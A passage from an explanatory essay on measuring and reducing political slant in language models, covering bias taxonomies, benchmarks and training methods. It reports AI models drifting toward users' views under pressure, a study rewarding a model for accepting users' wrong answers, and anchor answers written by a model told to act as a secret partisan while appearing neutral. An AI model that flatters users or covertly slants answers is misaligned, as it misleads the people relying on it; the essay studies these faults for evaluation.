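where $a$ is the model's fixed tilt and $k$ is how far its answers follow the user. The three kinds of press bias describe where $a$ comes from. They have no place for $k$, which here is four times as large. A negative $k$ would mean that the model pushes against whoever is asking.

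A defender of the fourth premise could reply that slant is by definition a systematic partisan tilt, so matching each user's politics is a different fault. This saves the premise but makes it less useful, because the liberal and the conservative have both still received slanted answers, and it doesn't help either of them that the slants are opposite.

Many tests can't detect this fault. The Danish researchers gave the chatbots no special background information, which is a reasonable way to find a default preference but doesn't show what a model does once it knows the user's politics. The testing company Vetto instead has models talk to simulated users with nine combinations of social and economic views, using six scenarios for each. It found that the most common failure was drifting towards the user under sustained pressure. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time on the first attempt, Claude Opus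 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. But Grok 4.3 had the least consistent framing of the frontier models in the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, so a model can resist pressure well and still treat the two sides differently.

### Requested slant, factual errors and patterns

Essays written on request pose a different problem because the user wants the slant, as when somebody asks for a Republican article. OpenAI's rubric exempts one-sided explanations that the user requested, and the US executive order on federal purchases makes a similar exception for partisan judgments that the user prompts. For such essays, the three kinds of bias apply only to the difference between two essays, one for each side.

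In *Through the LLM Looking Glass*, Kennedy, Imani and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models to write articles with Democratic and Republican slants on 1,000 political topics. Each model then chose which of its own articles it preferred, without being told how they had been produced. All seven tended to choose the Democratic article, from 52% of the time for Cohere's Command R+ to 76% for Microsoft's Phi-4. When a neutral article was added as a third option, Phi-4 chose the Democratic one 44% of the time.

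Picking the Democratic article may reveal a political preference, but a model might also pick it because it had written that article better, which would be a coverage bias in effort. Kennedy and colleagues had people check a sample of the articles, and these readers identified the intended leaning 75% of the time. The slant was therefore usually recognisable, but this check does not establish that the two sides' articles were equally good.

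Factual errors fit none of the three kinds. A model that gives the wrong election date in neutral language misleads the user without favouring a party. Errors count as slant only if they help one side more often than the other, so a tester has to record whom each one helps. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. At least 54% therefore failed without containing a factual error, but the combined figure doesn't separate partisan bias from a poor choice of sources.

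Some slant is visible only across many answers. Phan and colleagues give the example of a speech that was well received but included controversial claims. A writer can put either fact last, and each order leaves a different impression. Either order is fine in a single answer, but a model that always ends on the controversy for one party and on the good reception for the other is slanted.

One dropped story doesn't prove that a newspaper is biased either, but anybody can read a newspaper's back issues, while a chatbot's answers are scattered across private conversations, so researchers have to generate their own archive. Fortune (2025) reported that a team led by Sarah Cen asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily during the 2024 American campaign and collected more than 16 million answers. That is about 110 answers per question from each model, enough to see whether a model's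 treatment of a candidate changed during the campaign. The three kinds of bias still apply to such an archive, so the problem is more one of sampling than of classification.

### Other ways to divide up slant

The political communication scholar Robert Entman distinguished three senses of media bias in *Framing Bias* (2007). Distortion bias is news that misrepresents reality, content bias is news that favours one side of a conflict, and decision-making bias lies in the motives and assumptions of journalists. Factual errors fall under distortion bias. Decision-making bias includes intention, which matters legally because the US executive order concerns partisan judgments that developers build in deliberately.

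Entman's scheme is as short as D'Alessio and Allen's but gives testers less guidance, because refusals, word counts and tone would all fall under content bias, and outsiders can seldom observe a developer's motives. The two schemes work best together. Gatekeeping, coverage and statement bias can serve as subdivisions of content bias, with factual accuracy and intention examined separately.

*The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) offers a much finer scheme of thirteen types, not counting related concepts such as hate speech. It is based on a search that found 3,140 papers on detecting bias by computer. The taxonomy places gatekeeping and coverage bias at the level of reporting, meaning the general attention a topic receives, and statement bias at the level of the single text. Separate categories cover word choice and readers' biases.

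Three of these additions are useful for language models. The first is a separate term for omission within a text, which fits a model's answer better than gatekeeping does because the user has already chosen the story. The second is a set of finer distinctions in word choice. "A is punching B" reports an act, while "A is aggressive" presents the same act as a character trait, and a model could use the first form for one party's politicians and the second for the other's. The third is attention to the reader, because people who prefer to read what they agree with may also prefer to ask a chatbot leading questions.

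The drawback is that some types overlap. Spinde and colleagues list framing bias, which concerns subjective words, separately from framing effects, which concern how a text structures an issue. Phrasing bias and connotation bias both cover loaded words. Two graders could agree that a sentence is slanted but file it under different types, which would lower their measured agreement.

The Center for AI Safety's list is even longer, with 38 techniques in seven categories: information selection, framing and emphasis, linguistic manipulation, agency and causality, sourcing and authority, rhetorical deflection, and epistemic double standards. Information selection is mostly gatekeeping, and coverage, the space given to each side, appears as one technique under framing and emphasis. Most of the other techniques would count as statement bias, the broadest of the three kinds, so the list mainly subdivides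 that kind.

That detail helps a developer fix the model. "Mistakes were made" and "the CEO made mistakes" can describe the same event, but only the second identifies who made them, and a model could reserve the vaguer wording for one party. A model could also demand strong evidence for one side's claims and accept the other's at face value. The three-way split counts both faults simply as favourable treatment.

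The published Sentiment Consistency score combines all 38 techniques into one number, so readers can't tell which ones a model used. The list also mixes baselines, because it includes false balance while the benchmark itself rewards symmetry between the two sides. If the evidence clearly favours one side, a judge who applies both rules could fault a model both for treating the sides equally and for treating them differently.

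## Which kinds of bias training can change

Phan and colleagues also used the Center for AI Safety's list of 38 techniques as a training signal, in the most direct attempt so far to train political slant out of a language model. After training, their small model refused less, helped both sides more equally and described them in more similar terms. Its policy preferences moved towards the centre but stayed on the left.

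### Before and after alignment training

Researchers look for the source of a model's political bias by putting the same questions to the base model, which has had only pretraining, and to the version released after alignment training. Early results suggested that alignment training was the source. Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that models tended to lean further right before fine-tuning than after it, according to *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected 88,110 answers from 11 models and found that the models trained to follow instructions were generally further left.

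The way Faulborn and colleagues calculated their score may exaggerate the contrast. It is

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_R - d_R) - (a_L - d_L)\right],$$

where $a_R$ and $d_R$ are the shares of answers that agree and disagree with right-wing statements, and $a_L$ and $d_L$ are the same shares for left-wing ones. The score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything scores 0, and so does one that answers at random. Base models often answer erratically because nobody has trained them to follow instructions, so a score near zero may only mean that the model wasn't doing the task.

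In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developer publishes its training data and intermediate versions, on 239 statements from European voting advice applications. The base version, which had not yet had post-training, already leaned the same way as the later ones, broadly for social welfare and environmental protection and against restrictive migration policy. Its stances were weaker, though, and on two of the eight policy issues they weren't statistically significant.

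The training data also leaned left. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data and 6.3 to 1 in the example answers used for fine-tuning, although a smaller share of the fine-tuning examples was political. Across the eight issues, the data's stances correlated with the model's at 0.91 or higher at every stage. These correlations can't identify which stage was responsible, because all the datasets leaned the same way on every issue, so any of them would probably have correlated well with the model.

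*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) also compared base and instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning had a small or moderate effect on most of the seven questions tested but reversed the bias on a few, such as one about stay-at-home parenting. These studies suggest that alignment training more often strengthens or adjusts an existing lean than creates one.

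Alignment training can affect free text quite differently. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The base version took positions from both the left and the right. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The aligned version described the Medicare proposal neutrally and listed arguments for and against abortion access.

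Tam argues that the left lean models show on questionnaires may partly reflect the format, because a model that has to agree or disagree can't present both views. If so, the same training could make a model more one-sided on questionnaires and less one-sided in what it writes.

### Reward models trained on facts

Alignment training often uses a reward model to score answers, then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model is slanted, the assistant may become slanted too. Fulay and colleagues tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

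Those reward models had learned from people's preferences, so the raters' politics could have been the cause. To rule this out, the researchers trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four sets of facts, including science questions and simple everyday facts, and base models of three sizes. They removed the little political content they found in the data. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the new reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher, and the larger ones usually leaned further left.

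The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that truth-trained models favour left-leaning statements because those statements are more often true. If they were, the lean could be a correction when judged against the evidence. The models scored the left-leaning statement about 0.07 reward points higher on climate change, where scientific evidence matters a great deal, but about 0.23 higher on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values. On the death penalty, they scored the right-leaning statement about 0.15 higher.

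Writing style could also have caused the tilt, since false statements and right-leaning ones might share certain words. A simple model that counted short word sequences reproduced the tilt only for the everyday facts, which other language models had written.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests a third possible source of the left lean, the base model that developers build the reward model from. This would fit the 2024 results, because all the truth-trained models came from one family of base models, Pythia. But those results cannot show whether training on facts created the lean or exposed an existing one. The experiment also used small models and tested only reward models, so it is weak evidence that making today's assistants more truthful would move them left.

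### How Political Consistency Training works

Phan and colleagues published their method, Political Consistency Training, in May 2026. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the better ones more likely. They used it on Qwen3-14B and prepared the training material in four steps:

1. They took about 1,000 topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, and a language model kept the roughly 500 with a clear left-right divide in American or Western politics.
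2. For the helpfulness set, a language model wrote 500 requests of the form "Tell me how good X is" or "Tell me how bad X is", where X is a policy, position, movement or person on one side.
3. For the sentiment set, they wrote 500 open requests of the form "Tell me about X".
4. For each open request, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two anchor answers. Its instructions were to act as a secret left-wing activist for one and a secret right-wing activist for the other, while appearing neutral and making no false claims.

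Gemini 3.1 Pro also acted as both judges. The helpfulness judge rates answers to the first set from 0 to 5, which become rewards from −4 for refusals and extreme hedging to +2 for direct and thoughtful help. The sentiment judge compares each answer to an open request with the two anchors and rates it from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with 3 as the balanced midpoint. It also rates how helpful the answer is. The reward for an open request is the product of the two,

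$$r = r_{\text{balance}} \times r_{\text{help}},$$

where $r_{\text{balance}}$ is 4 at the midpoint, 2 one step away and 1 at either end, and $r_{\text{help}}$ is 3 for a substantive answer, 1 for fence-sitting and 0 for a broken one.

Suppose the model writes four answers to "Tell me about gun control":

| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
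| Slightly slanted and substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, here 6.25, so only the first answer becomes more likely. Multiplying the rewards matters most for useless answers. It gives a balanced but broken answer 0 points, whereas adding them would give it 4, the same as a substantive but strongly slanted answer.

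Training on both sets is meant to block the two shortcuts described earlier, hedging everything and arguing whatever the user wants.

The judges score each answer separately and, despite the method's name, never compare an answer about one side with an answer about the other. Answers about the two sides should become more alike because they have the same target.

### What changed in each kind

The refusal and even-handedness figures below come from Anthropic's paired prompts, which differ considerably in wording from the training prompts.

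| Measure | Kind of bias | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Gatekeeping | 4% | 0% |
| Even-handedness score | Mostly coverage | 82% | 98% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | None, because it measures a level | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Sentiment Consistency | All three, combined | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Position on the policy axis | Statement (stance) | −8.1 | −5.0 |

A model that refuses nothing can't refuse one side more than the other, which explains the gatekeeping result. But Qwen3-14B seldom refused these requests before training, so there was little to fix. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would work on a model with the large refusal gaps that Liu and colleagues found for requests about China.

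The coverage gain is more impressive because fewer refusals can explain at most half of the 16-point improvement. If 4% of answers were refusals, they could have caused at most about 8% of the pairs to fail, but 18% failed. The rest of the gain came from pairs in which the model had already answered both requests. The gain didn't come from dropping counterarguments either, since the share of answers that volunteered opposing perspectives rose slightly, from 39% to 43%.

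Sentiment Consistency nearly tripled, and the gain also appeared with other judges, though its size varied. It was 41 points with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 25 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two of the five request forms in the test use almost the same wording as the helpfulness prompts, which could have inflated the result. Those two forms showed gains of 40 and 55 points, but the other three still showed gains of 33 to 40 points.

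The trained model also still shows some bias. If "no bias" counts as 100%, "slight bias" as 50% and "frequent bias" as 0%, its average score of 61.5% is closer to slight bias than to none.

Phan and colleagues also tested the model on a task very different from its training. The model chose between outcomes for different groups of people, and the researchers calculated how many lives in one group it treated as equal to one life in another. Before training, its valuations of people with various political orientations differed from its valuation of moderates by a typical factor of about 28. Afterwards the factor was about 5. Training the model to describe topics evenly had evidently affected choices that involved no description, although a factor of 5 is still far from equal.

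### Policy preferences after the training

On the axis of policy preferences described earlier, where Democrats have negative scores, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0.

The paper emphasizes different parts of this result in the figure caption and the main text. The caption calls the preferences "measurably more balanced" but adds that the model "stays within the same range as the baseline". The main text says the training makes preferences more centrist but is aimed at covert manipulation, not overt leaning. It also notes that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position.

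These descriptions are compatible because the model moved more than a third of the way to zero but is still on the Democratic side. It is level with Claude Opus 4.7 and about midway between simulated versions of Joe Biden (−9.4) and Tulsi Gabbard (−1.0). Zero has no fixed political meaning on this axis, and another language model simulated the politicians' preferences, so the direction of the change is more informative than its exact size.

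Whether the remaining lean matters depends on the request. The trained model is better for someone who wants an essay for each side, but it will probably still give a left-leaning answer when asked to pick a policy.

### How far the result can be trusted

The anchors define what counts as balanced, so if one is farther from the center than the other, training would push the model's answers toward that side. For example, on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), a left anchor at −6 and a right anchor at +2 have a midpoint of −2, so a slightly left-leaning answer would get the highest reward.

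Phan and colleagues checked the anchors with a judge model and found that 97.6% of Gemini's pairs were usable, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. But a pair counted as usable if the judge could tell the two answers apart, so a pair at −6 and +2 would pass. The researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest testing anchors that people have written and labelled.

Language models also filtered the topics, wrote the anchors and scored the answers. The main evaluation used GPT-5.5, which avoids testing the trained model with the same judge used in training, but if both judges fail to detect the same slant, the evaluation would still miss it. Human ratings of answers from before and after training would be a useful check.

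The balance reward is also highest at the midpoint regardless of the evidence. The topic filter removed pure science disputes, but many political topics are partly factual, and the reward could encourage false balance on those. Most of the topics are American, and a country with five parties has no single midpoint between left and right.

The experiment covers only single questions and answers. A model that treats both sides alike at first could still drift towards the user's views over a long conversation, which is the failure Vetto found most often.

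### Labelling biased feedback

Political Consistency Training needs a judge that can recognise balance. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to get balanced answers from a model trained only on biased ones. They labelled each example with the perspective of whoever would evaluate it, so that the model would learn to connect the slant with the label. When the model is later used, its prompt contains the label "UNBIASED", which did not appear in the training data.

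Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on articles written from strongly or moderately progressive or conservative perspectives. The articles had no labels in the baseline condition, shuffled labels that no longer matched them in the second, and correct labels in the third. The team repeated the training five times and tested the results with Anthropic's paired prompts.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Even-handedness score | Refusals |
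|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Fine-tuned with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| Not fine-tuned, told to be unbiased | 82.0% | 8.7% |

Correct labels raised the score by 15 points. The shuffled condition shows that the extra text alone didn't cause the gain. But the original model did much better than any fine-tuned version, so the labels recovered only about half of the points lost to the biased articles.

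The experiment may also be weaker evidence about partisan slant than it seems. If progressive and conservative articles were about equally common, the training data favoured neither side overall, and the unlabelled model could have become erratic without leaning left or right. An even-handedness score can't distinguish this from a partisan lean. A better test would use mostly progressive or mostly conservative articles and report which side the failures favoured. The researchers also note that the grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, was closely related to the model that wrote the articles.

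Developers may find it easier to describe raters' biases than to find unbiased raters, but they would still have to know what those biases are. The researchers in this experiment knew because they had requested the biases.

Harris and colleagues also tried the method on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which doesn't fit any of the three kinds of bias. They rewarded a model for accepting users' wrong answers to simple sums and labelled how easily the evaluator could be swayed. With correct labels, the model accepted wrong answers 22% of the time on average, compared with 48% without labels. But three of the nine training runs failed, and nobody has shown that the method works for political opinions.

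### Instructions in the system prompt

A developer can also change a model's answers without further training, by adding instructions to the system prompt. Anthropic's web interface for Claude includes instructions on political even-handedness, which programmers who use the API don't get by default. According to Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, these instructions tell Claude to use neutral terminology, avoid unsolicited political opinions and be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which requires stating a view so well that its supporters would recognise it as their own.

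When Phan and colleagues added these instructions to Claude Opus 4.7, its Sentiment Consistency rose and its Helpfulness Consistency fell by about the same amount. The fall came mainly from answers that went from fully to partly helpful.

Part of this trade-off comes from the scoring. The helpfulness judge lowers an answer's score for piling up caveats, or for giving pros and cons when the user asked for only one side. Instructions that make Claude mention the other side more often will therefore lower its helpfulness score, even if some readers prefer the result.

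Political Consistency Training raised both scores and looks better than prompting, but the prompt was tested on Claude and the training on Qwen. Qwen is a much weaker model with more room to improve, so testing the same prompt on untrained Qwen would be a fairer comparison.

Other studies also found that instructions help up to a point. In a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, readers saw less slant when models had been told to be neutral. A centrist instruction mostly made Gemma 3 27B express the same opinions more mildly. Anthropic says the system prompt is "not a foolproof method" but can make a substantial difference. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored well on even-handedness even without one.

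### What the companies report

Anthropic has trained Claude on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024. This "character training" uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that better match a written list of traits. Roytburg reports that the aims include not swaying users on high-stakes political questions and not implying that one ideology is superior. Anthropic's *election safeguards update* of April 2026 describes the same approach, with system prompts used to reinforce it.

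Character training is a plausible reason for Claude's high scores, but the scores alone can't show how much it contributed, because successive Claude models also differ in size, data and other training. Measuring its effect would require comparing two versions of one model, trained identically except for the political traits.

OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models improved on all five of its axes, including refusals, but doesn't say which changes in training were responsible.

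Later releases may not keep such gains. In Phan and colleagues' tests of OpenAI models, Helpfulness Consistency fell from 86.8% for GPT-5 to 50.8% for GPT-5.2, then recovered to 76.3% for GPT-5.5. Sentiment Consistency fell from 42.6% to 35.4%, then rose to 38.0%. These measures differ from OpenAI's, but the results suggest that a developer should repeat its political tests with every release.

### The issues and sources a model chooses

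All these political training experiments used prompts that named a subject or a position, so they don't show whether training can change which issues a model raises when a user asks an open question, such as what matters most in an election.

Training usually rewards answers one at a time, which is poorly suited to correcting bias in which issues a model mentions. Suppose a model names three issues per answer, and over 100 answers it mentions crime 80 times and health care 20 times. Each list may be reasonable, so a judge who sees only that list has nothing to penalise. A developer would have to score a batch of answers together against a baseline, such as a survey of voters' concerns.

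Alignment training may narrow the range of answers a model gives. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) gave models 4,442 open requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", to which one model answered "Monarch" every time. They counted a model as biased on a request if more than 65% of its answers were the same. The share of requests on which OLMo 3 7B was biased rose from 17.8% after pretraining to 35.8% after fine-tuning on examples and 51.5% after the last stage of training. The requests weren't about politics, but if training has the same effect on answers about political issues, a model could name the same few issues to almost everyone.

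Source choice is even harder to change, because training can affect which of the retrieved pages a model cites but not which pages the search engine returns. OpenAI said it left web search out of its evaluation because search involves separate systems. In the earlier example, the engine returned 40 left-leaning articles and 20 right-leaning ones. To cite five of each, a model would have to use one in eight of the left-leaning articles and one in four of the right-leaning ones. The model would have to favor right-leaning articles to offset the slant in the search results, and any change to the search engine could upset the balance.

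### A lower score or a different disposition

A model's bias score can fall because the model has lost a tendency or because the tendency no longer shows under the test conditions. Tam examined the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish between the two. Language models represent text as long lists of numbers, and earlier work had found a direction in those numbers that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. The direction was still present after alignment training, but the 84 test prompts spanned less than a quarter of their base-model range along it.

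Tam then changed the numbers inside both versions as they generated text. Pushing the base model towards a pattern associated with attacks on Joe Biden made it call federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the aligned model still described them in a balanced way after the same push. Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the text.

Alignment training may weaken the connection without eliminating it, so "cuts" may be too strong. In the earlier work, pushing the aligned model along the whole partisan direction reversed its stance on some prompts. At the strongest setting in Tam's experiment, a push along that direction moves the internal partisan score by 12 points, compared with about 1.5 for the narrower pattern. Tam studied only one fairly small model from 2024.

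A model needs an internal distinction between the parties to write a convincing speech for either one, or to detect that its own answer is one-sided, so the surviving structure isn't a fault in itself. The concern is how easily it affects answers that ought to be balanced.

Vo and colleagues call a bias "deep" if it persists when the same question is set in a different everyday scenario, and "shallow" if it doesn't. Further training to make answers more varied reduced the share of requests with a deep bias by 4.5 percentage points and the share with a shallow bias by 10.3 points. They conclude that deep biases are harder to remove, but shallow biases were also more common before this training. If the starting rates were the 10.8% and 25.0% they measured for the fine-tuned OLMo model, both shares fell by about two fifths. The difference is clearer when only the prompt is changed, which on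 the same assumption reduced deep biases by about 15% and shallow biases by about 23%.

Fine-tuning can make a model less even-handed, even when the model is told to be unbiased. With that instruction, Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.0% for even-handedness before Harris and colleagues fine-tuned it on 6,300 slanted examples with shuffled labels, and 49.4% afterwards. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could accidentally make it less balanced, so it should test the adapted version rather than rely on the original developer's score.
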